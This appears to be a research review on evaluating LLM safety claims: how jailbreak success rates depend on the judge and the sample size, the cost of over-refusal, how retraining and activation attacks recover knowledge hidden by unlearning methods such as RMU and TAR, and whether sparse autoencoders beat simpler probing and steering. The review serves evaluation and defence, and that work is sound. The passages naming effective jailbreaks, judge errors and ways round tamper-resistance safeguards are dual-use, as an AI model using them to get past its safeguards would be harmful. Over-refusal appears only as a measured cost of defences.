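Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

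The study is small, and nobody has checked Qwen3's accuracy as a judge in this setting. Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, so that attack may rank first under Qwen3 partly because the model is biased toward responses to its own wording. The evidence for the translation attack's drop is stronger, because the researchers' own reading supports it.

It also agrees with earlier work. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic translations against GPT-4, and found that the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a judge that gives each response a score:

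score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge's ratings for "specific" and "convincing" are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse but contains nothing useful scores 0. Nguyen and colleagues gave these scoring instructions to Qwen3 and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Keyword matching's error also varied so much between attacks that it tended to rank them in the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.394, whereas StrongREJECT's was 0.846.

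One reason attacks are ranked in the wrong order is that many jailbreaks make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower its scores the most. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse mathematics questions, which have answers that can be checked, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. Some attacks left accuracy almost unchanged and others cut it by up to 92%, even when they were equally good at preventing refusals. The loss is smaller for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

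### How judge errors distort a comparison

Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Let α be the true success rate for single attempts, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

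*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an automated judge exaggerated the difference between two models. OpenAI had compared its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. Under the automated judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the jailbreaks and Claude about 78.9% (p ≈ 0.004), figures that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated both models' resistance, but Claude's more. These public results therefore give little support to the claim that o1 was more resistant, although Beyer and colleagues accept that OpenAI's larger internal tests support its overall conclusion.

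Errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, the measured success rate after 50 attempts would be 39.5% even if none had worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this happens in practice. Human raters agreed with a StrongREJECT judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling those 1,437 from the rest.

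That result can be true even though StrongREJECT agrees well with people. Suppose 3 in 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The judge is correct on about 99% of responses, yet only 21% of the responses it flags are harmful. An attack that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first flagged response will often stop at a harmless one.

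The same study looked at Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as real successes. This correction may understate Best-of-N's success rate, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one real success. A better check is to have people read several flagged responses for each request.

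A defence can also change how often the judge is wrong. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly report successful attacks more often for models trained with Circuit Breakers than for ordinary models, probably because the defence makes models produce unusual text. Judge errors can therefore make a defence look worse as well as better. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

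### Reproducible rates that are not comparable

These problems do not mean that published rates were carelessly measured or invented. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, with the original code for 22 of them. The researchers tested each attack with the original paper's requests, target model and settings, and with its judge where practical. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones.

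Individual attacks varied more, with differences from −16 to +20 points and an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. The agents got an extra round of repairs when a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, but not when it exceeded it. Without that round, the average signed difference would probably have been 1 or 2 points below zero, which is still small. The published rates are therefore fairly reproducible as a group.

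Reproducing published attack success rates does not make them comparable, as DeepInception shows. Its original paper reported a success rate of 41.6% against GPT-4, and the rebuilt version scored 42.0%. On Nguyen and colleagues' three models, the same attack averaged from 0% to 66%, depending on the judge. Each figure may be correct for its own test.

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. One attack never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B but always succeeded against Qwen3 14B. If two papers test their attacks on different models, their published rates are weak evidence about which attack is stronger. Even this common test did not control for the number of attempts, because each attack kept its own default.

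A paper may also omit details that matter. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions the agents built from the paper alone with versions built using the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported an average of 77.0%. Someone who rebuilds a rival's attack from its description may easily underestimate the attack, and so overestimate the defence under test.

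Beyer and colleagues found similar effects in GCG, even though its code is public. Its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and rules for which tokens the attack may use. On Llama 2 7B, failing to account for one invisible space at the start of the model's response lowered the rate from 91% to 63%. Each test used 100 requests, so chance could explain part of the range on Llama 3.1 but not the drop on Llama 2.

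### How large a difference a test can detect

Researchers often use small sets of requests because attacks are expensive to run. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. If an attack succeeds on a share p̂ of n requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 64%. With 50 successes in 100 requests, the interval runs from 40% to 60%.

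Comparing two methods adds a second source of error. If each method is tested on its own n requests and both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / n). That is 10 percentage points for 50 requests per method and 7.1 for 100. The last column of the table gives the true gap that a test of each size would detect four times out of five.

| Requests per method | 95% interval around a measured 50% | Smallest significant gap (points) | True gap usually detected (points) |
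|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 20 | 28 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 14 | 20 |
| 313 | 44% to 56% | 8 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 4 | 6 |

A paper that reports a drop from 50% to 40% on 100 requests has therefore not shown an improvement by this test. Rates near 0% or 100% vary less, so smaller gaps can be significant there. Fifty requests are also enough to detect a large effect, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. In the October 2025 retest, for example, 80 cases were enough to show that search attacks succeeded much more often than fixed attacks.

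Researchers can detect smaller gaps if they test both methods on the same requests. Suppose two defences give the same result on 90 of 100 requests, and the newer one does better on nine of the other ten. The gap is only 8 points, but a nine-to-one split is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding this split requires both defences' results on every request, but papers usually publish only totals, so a reader comparing totals from two papers cannot calculate it.

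The confidence interval also assumes that the requests are a fair sample of what the test is meant to cover. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for essentially the same instructions, so the benchmark provides less information than 520 distinct requests would. Some requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten that another benchmark had listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities, and judged that only one was a clear violation. Counting answers to the other nine as successful attacks can overstate both a model's failures and the benefit of a defence that blocks them.

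### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Less extreme defences can also lower the rate by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. XSTest, a common test for it, has 250 harmless requests, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

Beyer and colleagues found that papers on defences rarely report over-refusal. Many include only tests of general ability, such as exam questions. A defended model can do well on these and still refuse many ordinary questions about medicines, crime or computer security.

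Suppose defence A lets 20% of attacks succeed and refuses 2% of harmless requests, while defence B lets 10% succeed and refuses 12%. B is twice as good on attack success rate alone. If a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, switching from A to B stops 10 more attacks but also refuses 9,990 more harmless requests. The switch may be worthwhile if a successful attack could cause a disaster, but probably not if it would only produce an insult.

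Tests of over-refusal also have sampling error. In OpenAI's comparison, o1 answered about 92.8% of the XSTest requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 88.8%. Beyer and colleagues calculated a p-value of about 0.12, so the gap of 4 points was not significant. A defence could refuse an extra 4% of harmless requests and still show no significant increase in over-refusal. Larger tests would take little compute, since each harmless request needs only one response and no attack.

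If the defences have adjustable thresholds, researchers can set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests and then compare their attack success rates. If B still has the lower rate, its advantage does not come simply from refusing more requests.

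## What happens to a claim when the attacker may do more?

Most of the retests so far gave the attacker roughly the powers the original paper allowed. Other critics let the attacker do more, such as change the model's weights. A claim can then be true as stated but fail for a developer who publishes a model's weights. This has happened repeatedly in research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models.

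### Unlearning and RMU

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that it improves on training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak would not be able to extract knowledge that had been removed. They published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, along with an unlearning method that became known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

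RMU uses a forget set F of texts on hazardous topics and a retain set R of ordinary texts. Let M(t) be the model's activations at one layer for token t, and M_ref(t) the original model's activations there. Training minimises

L_RMU = E_{x∈F}[ (1/|x|) Σₜ ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_{x∈R}[ (1/|x|) Σₜ ‖M(t) − M_ref(t)‖² ].

Here u is a fixed random vector, c scales it, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards noise, and the second keeps the activations for other text unchanged. Li and colleagues also describe a close variant, CUT, that replaces the noise with a shift from "expert" towards "novice" activations.

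CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Three older unlearning methods lowered it to between 45.2% and 59.5%. They also did more damage to general knowledge, which Li and colleagues measured with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. CUT lowered the MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%, and the older methods lowered it to 53.7% or less. Against an attacker who can only ask questions, CUT was a clear improvement, although it also lowered accuracy on introductory virology from 52.4% to 22.9%.

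Two further tests seemed to show that the knowledge had been removed. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did little better than guessing. GCG failed to extract the answers to two questions from a larger model in 2,500 steps, although fewer than 50 had been enough before unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They had designed the method for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. They also reported that further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost knowledge.

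### Was the knowledge removed or hidden?

If a model answers correctly after more training, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, largely ruled out reteaching by training on a few harmless texts that did not contain the answers. They also used attacks that leave the weights unchanged and so can only draw on knowledge already in the model.

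They compared RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and with ordinary refusal training using DPO. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions alone | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Answers read from intermediate layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised text before the question | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
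| Altered activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on ten harmless examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Training on ten harmless examples restored most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed, and altering the activations restored all of it. RMU resisted only the attempt to read answers from intermediate layers, which agrees with the original probe results. The other three attacks recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained model. These results overturn the claim that RMU protects better than refusal training against an attacker with access to the weights. NPO did better than refusal training against every attack in the table, but training on 1,000 harmless examples restored the knowledge in all three models.

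Multiple-choice accuracy may overstate what an attacker gains. Łucki and colleagues found that some attacks got the RMU model to choose correct answers without restoring its ability to hold a conversation. Those attacks are less dangerous in practice, but the correct answers still show that the knowledge was in the model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that permits more retraining. They chose facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into a training set T and a test set V. They applied unlearning to both sets, retrained the model on T alone, and tested it on V. Since T contains no information about V, correct answers above the level of guessing must come from knowledge that the model still had. They measured

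recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

For RMU and two other methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% on everything Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing also produces correct answers. If the original model scored 65%, the unlearned one recovered to 57%, and guessing scored 25%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Even then, unlearning would have hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

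Deeb and Roger checked their assumption with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then taught a model the birthdays and applied three unlearning methods, two of which had recovery rates below 35%. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge learned in the original training.

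A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge remained, but a low one does not prove removal, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some facts does not help recover the others. The test also needs independent facts, which makes it unsuitable for skills such as programming.

### TAR and the length of an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect models whose weights are public. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), applies the idea of adversarial training to weights instead of images. During training, it simulates an attacker who retrains the model for 64 steps, and adjusts the starting weights θ so that this fails:

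min_θ λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

The term attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated retraining. L_TR is low when the retrained model's predictions on hazardous text remain uncertain, L_retain is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and the two λ values set the balance between these losses. The threat model covers retraining within reasonable limits, such as 500 steps. It excludes jailbreaks and attackers who have the resources to repeat a large share of the model's original training, since they could train their own model.

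The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B, with the last column averaged over 26 retraining attacks.

| Defence | General knowledge | Biology questions before retraining | Biology questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR's lead over RMU is large, but so is the loss of general knowledge it causes. A milder setting kept general knowledge at 62.5% and still held the biology score to 39.9% after retraining. The average overstates TAR's protection, however, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR resisted some kinds of retraining less well than others. After attacks of one kind, the biology score was 58.7% when they had left that kind out of TAR's training and 29.7% when they had included it. TAR's protection therefore depends partly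 on which attacks its developers anticipate, as was also true of defences against prompt injection.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, largely under the original papers' threat models. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed at the time that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks five times, shuffling the training data differently each time, and in some runs this alone defeated both defences. For RepNoise, the published results fell within the new range, but at two of the settings tested, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Attackers can rerun their training and keep the best result, so the worst run matters more to the defender than the typical one.

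Other small changes had large effects. Qi and colleagues got different results when they ran the same attack with different training software, slightly changed its settings, or altered the format of the test questions.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two mistakes. First, their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model vulnerable to changes in how a question was asked. They cleaned the data and trained new models that didn't have this weakness. Second, a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the tests had reused data orders from TAR's own training. After they fixed this, TAR withstood nearly all the attacks for 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. The table above gives the corrected figures.

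The retest therefore reduced the claimed resistance from thousands of steps to hundreds, without giving the attacker any new powers. Other defences show the same gap. *TamperBench* (2026), which runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, cites an earlier observation that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

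### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep hazardous text out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposed this as a safeguard for open models. Deeb and Roger had earlier dismissed it as impractical because the datasets are so large, and Li and colleagues had pointed out that users could put the knowledge back by retraining. But with filtering, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes much more training than uncovering knowledge it already has.

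*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It cites a test on language models in which undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. That is 20 times the 500 steps that TAR withstood, though the comparison is rough because the models and the size of each step differ. In the paper's own tests, on protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

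An attacker who has the missing texts could still reverse the filtering with far less training than a new model needs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that language models train on trillions of tokens, and 305 million is only 0.03% of one trillion. Filtering also only works if a developer trains the model from the start, so it cannot fix an existing one. And someone who already has a hazardous document can include it in a prompt.

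Filtering has itself become a baseline. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and periodically adjusted them during training to do worse on the unwanted subject, using medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. To make their 1-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of such text as with filtering alone.

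This is a large improvement on the stated measure, but it may be less secure than the multiple suggests. Filtering works because the knowledge is absent, whereas DETER adds an obstacle to learning it, which attackers may find ways around. Deeb and Roger got around RepNoise by searching more widely over training settings, and their retraining then worked as well as it did on the undefended model. A similar search against DETER would fairly test its advantage, since Glarou and Jaggi claim that it resists retraining.

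### When is a wider threat model fair?

A critic who widens the threat model may be correcting a claim or addressing a different one. Which of these it is depends on what the original paper claimed and on what people use the technique for.

Li and colleagues said that their method did not protect open models from retraining, so showing that retraining undoes RMU does not refute them. But they also claimed that the method did more than hide the knowledge. That claim is about what the weights contain, so its truth does not depend on what an attacker can do. Łucki and colleagues acknowledged that RMU's threat model assumes an attacker who cannot see the weights, but they needed access to the weights to measure what they contained, so their criticism of this claim is fair. Their use of optimised text is also fair, because Li and colleagues had offered the failure of GCG as evidence of robustness.

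Closed models can also be retrained, because some developers let customers train them through an online service. Li and colleagues proposed applying unlearning after the customer's training and before the customer can use the model. Their claim therefore depends on the developer repeating the unlearning each time, and it doesn't cover a service that applies unlearning only once, before customers train the model.

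TAR is meant to withstand retraining, so testing it against more data orders and training settings is fair. Defeating TAR with a jailbreak would not refute the claim made for it, because Tamirisa and colleagues excluded jailbreaks from the start. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also has to consider jailbreaks, so they could not rely on TAR alone.

Qi and colleagues compare this with safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Opening the safe with explosives would not disprove the rating, but a buyer who expects that kind of attack needs a different safe. An equally specific claim about a language model would state the permitted kinds of tampering, the amount of training and data, and the worst result over repeated runs.

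## Do sparse autoencoders improve on simpler interpretability methods?

Łucki and colleagues had to examine a model's internal activations to find out whether unlearning had removed its knowledge. One of the most popular interpretability tools for this kind of inspection is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which its developers proposed as an improvement on studying a network's neurons one at a time. Researchers later compared SAEs with other simple methods too, and SAEs often performed worse.

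### The case against single neurons

A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs one number, its activation, for each token the network reads. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could explain them. The median neuron scored 0, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

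The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then reacts to all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. But if only one concept is present, multiplying the activations by each direction gives 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the concept that is present. If two concepts are present, each comes out at half strength, so superposition works well only when few concepts are active at once.

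An SAE tries to learn such directions from the activations. Let x be a list of activations at one point in the model. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values z, and a decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ.

The function σ sets low values to zero, and dⱼ is the direction that feature j adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W_enc, the directions dⱼ and the offsets b to minimise

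L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. S(z) grows with the number or size of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Training uses no labels, so afterwards a person or a language model has to describe each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. The original claim was that these features would correspond to single concepts far more often than neurons do.

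### Better reconstruction and better features

Early SAEs used the sum of the feature values as the penalty S(z), which encourages sparsity but also makes the active features weaker than they should be. Researchers soon proposed new versions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several alternatives.

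| Variant | How it chooses the active features |
|---|---|
| Gated | Decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is |
| JumpReLU | Keeps a feature if its value passes a learned threshold |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of features for every input |
| BatchTopK | Shares a total number of features across a batch of inputs |

Papers on these variants usually compared reconstruction error at the same sparsity, meaning the average number of active features per token, because an SAE that uses more features can reconstruct activations more accurately. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK. Its results against JumpReLU were mixed when researchers measured how much the SAE's reconstructions worsened the model's predictions.

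Reconstruction is easy to measure, but an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the concepts the model uses, which was the goal. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, researchers generated artificial data from 128 known features so they could check whether an SAE had found them. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50, even though keeping more makes reconstruction easier. Researchers can't run the same check on real language models, because the true features aren't known.

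Reconstruction scores can also look better than they are. Researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and report

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Each L is the model's prediction loss, measured first with the activations set to zero, then with the reconstruction in place, and then with the activations unchanged. If these losses are 10, 2.5 and 2, the SAE recovers 94% of the loss, but lowering a model's loss from 2.5 to 2 may take a great deal of training. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from general trends in training. Leo Gao, who had led the work on TopK, basically agreed and called the usual score misleadingly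 high.

### Adding SAEs to the toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argued that if SAEs help researchers understand models, they should also help with a practical task that is hard to fake. They tested this with probing, which means predicting from a model's activations whether a text has some property, such as being a front-page headline. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and used the language models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

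The ordinary probes used the model's activations at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on the k SAE features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples. The SAE computed these features from the same activations, and k was usually 16 or 128. The five baselines were logistic regression on the activations themselves, logistic regression on their main components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each method was tried with ten settings.

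They also had to decide how to compare one new method with five old ones. Reporting whichever of many SAE probes did best on the test data would favour SAEs by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". Let B be the set of baseline methods, and let V(m) and T(m) be method m's scores on validation and test data. A practitioner without SAEs picks the method m₀ in B with the highest V. A practitioner with SAEs picks m₁, the method with the highest V among B and the SAE probes. The benefit of having SAEs is

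T(m₁) − T(m₀).

This is zero when the practitioner would not have picked the SAE probe, and negative when the SAE probe scored best on the validation data but did worse on the test data. The scores were AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. That was no great surprise, since a method that starts from meaningful features should help most when data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried four harder conditions:

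- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced data, with between 5% and 95% of examples in the yes class.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data, where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average benefit in any of the settings tested. When labels were wrong or the data had shifted, the validation examples no longer represented the test data fairly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe often did worse on shifted data. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it probably represented something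 narrower than its description suggested.

An earlier Anthropic study (Bricken et al., 2024) had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain the one dataset it used, so they could not rule out that the result was right for that dataset. But they found that a weak baseline could also explain the result. The Anthropic researchers had used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. They did the same with the raw activations for the baseline, which works badly because the highest value of a single raw activation need not mean anything.

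A better baseline learns which tokens to attend to. If xₜ is the list of activations at token t, it computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q).

Training sets both the list q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines what the probe detects. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that used the whole text beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but that figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use the whole text too.

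These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper describes a sample of 60, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Even against the weaker baseline, SAE probes lost on about four in five datasets, so the overall result does not depend on the size of the drop.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two choices that could have favoured the baselines. They used the model layer where the baselines worked best, and they tried five types of classifier on the raw activations but only one on SAE features. They accepted that a better SAE probe might exist, and pointed to a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which a modified SAE probe beat the baselines. In that study, the SAE probes used the whole text, while the baselines used only the last token. The modified probe also converted each feature to on or off, which Kantamneni and colleagues found did not help much.

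They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Changes of research priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. These results are not fully independent of those from Kantamneni and colleagues, because three members of the team had also worked on that probing study. In December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead pick problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on them.

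Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the previous year from decomposing models into components towards work that should help AI safety within 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and the concern that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Such decisions are weak evidence about SAEs in particular, because a team may drop a technique that works when another problem becomes more urgent.

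### Steering and AxBench

Researchers also use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. To make a model write about baseball, they find a feature labelled "baseball", fix its value at some strength α, and leave everything else alone. If z_f is the feature's usual value and d_f its direction, the new activations are

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f.

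In 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering. A model answers ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall rating is

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall. A fluent, helpful answer that mentions the concept awkwardly, with scores of 2, 2 and 1, gets 1.5. Steering therefore scores poorly if it is too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

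Simple methods beat SAEs on AxBench. The best was prompting, which means telling the model to include a given concept. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only a small set of added weights, also did well. These results undermine the claim that SAEs are a good way to control a model, but they don't show that SAE features are meaningless.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had tested SAEs with badly labelled features, whose labels came from a language model that read examples of text. They instead labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and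 kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

With these labels, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA result on several forums and was well above the SAE result that Wu and colleagues had reported, but it remained below prompting. The improvement also appeared at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop their method, so it was not just a product of tuning.

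Besides changing the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best of 20 strengths α for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. They tested each choice on instructions that had not been used to make it, so the scores should not be inflated, but the method still received more tuning than in AxBench. They also used SAEs with fewer active features, though this seemed to make little difference.

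The concepts had changed as well. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the old labels, possibly because words like "baseball" are easier to understand than a generated description. The LoRA figure came from the original study, which used the original concepts, so Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones. LoRA might have improved too. They reply that SAEs now also scored nearly as well as prompting on the rating for including the concept, where both methods used the same tags. That is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do, but it doesn't show that SAEs would match LoRA on the same concepts.

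### Whether a method with labels is the same method

The experiment used the kind of SAE that AxBench had tested, which is trained without labels, and the researchers used labels only to choose among its features. The result therefore weakens one reading of AxBench, that SAEs contain no directions suitable for steering. They do contain some, but the usual way of labelling them had hidden which ones were suitable.

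The original appeal of SAEs was that researchers would not need labelled examples of each concept. Someone with thousands of posts tagged by topic can find a direction for baseball without an SAE, for instance by subtracting the average activations on other posts from the average on posts about baseball. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results for this kind of subtraction on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. It scored 84.5 with raw activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap, but the simpler method was clearly better as tested.

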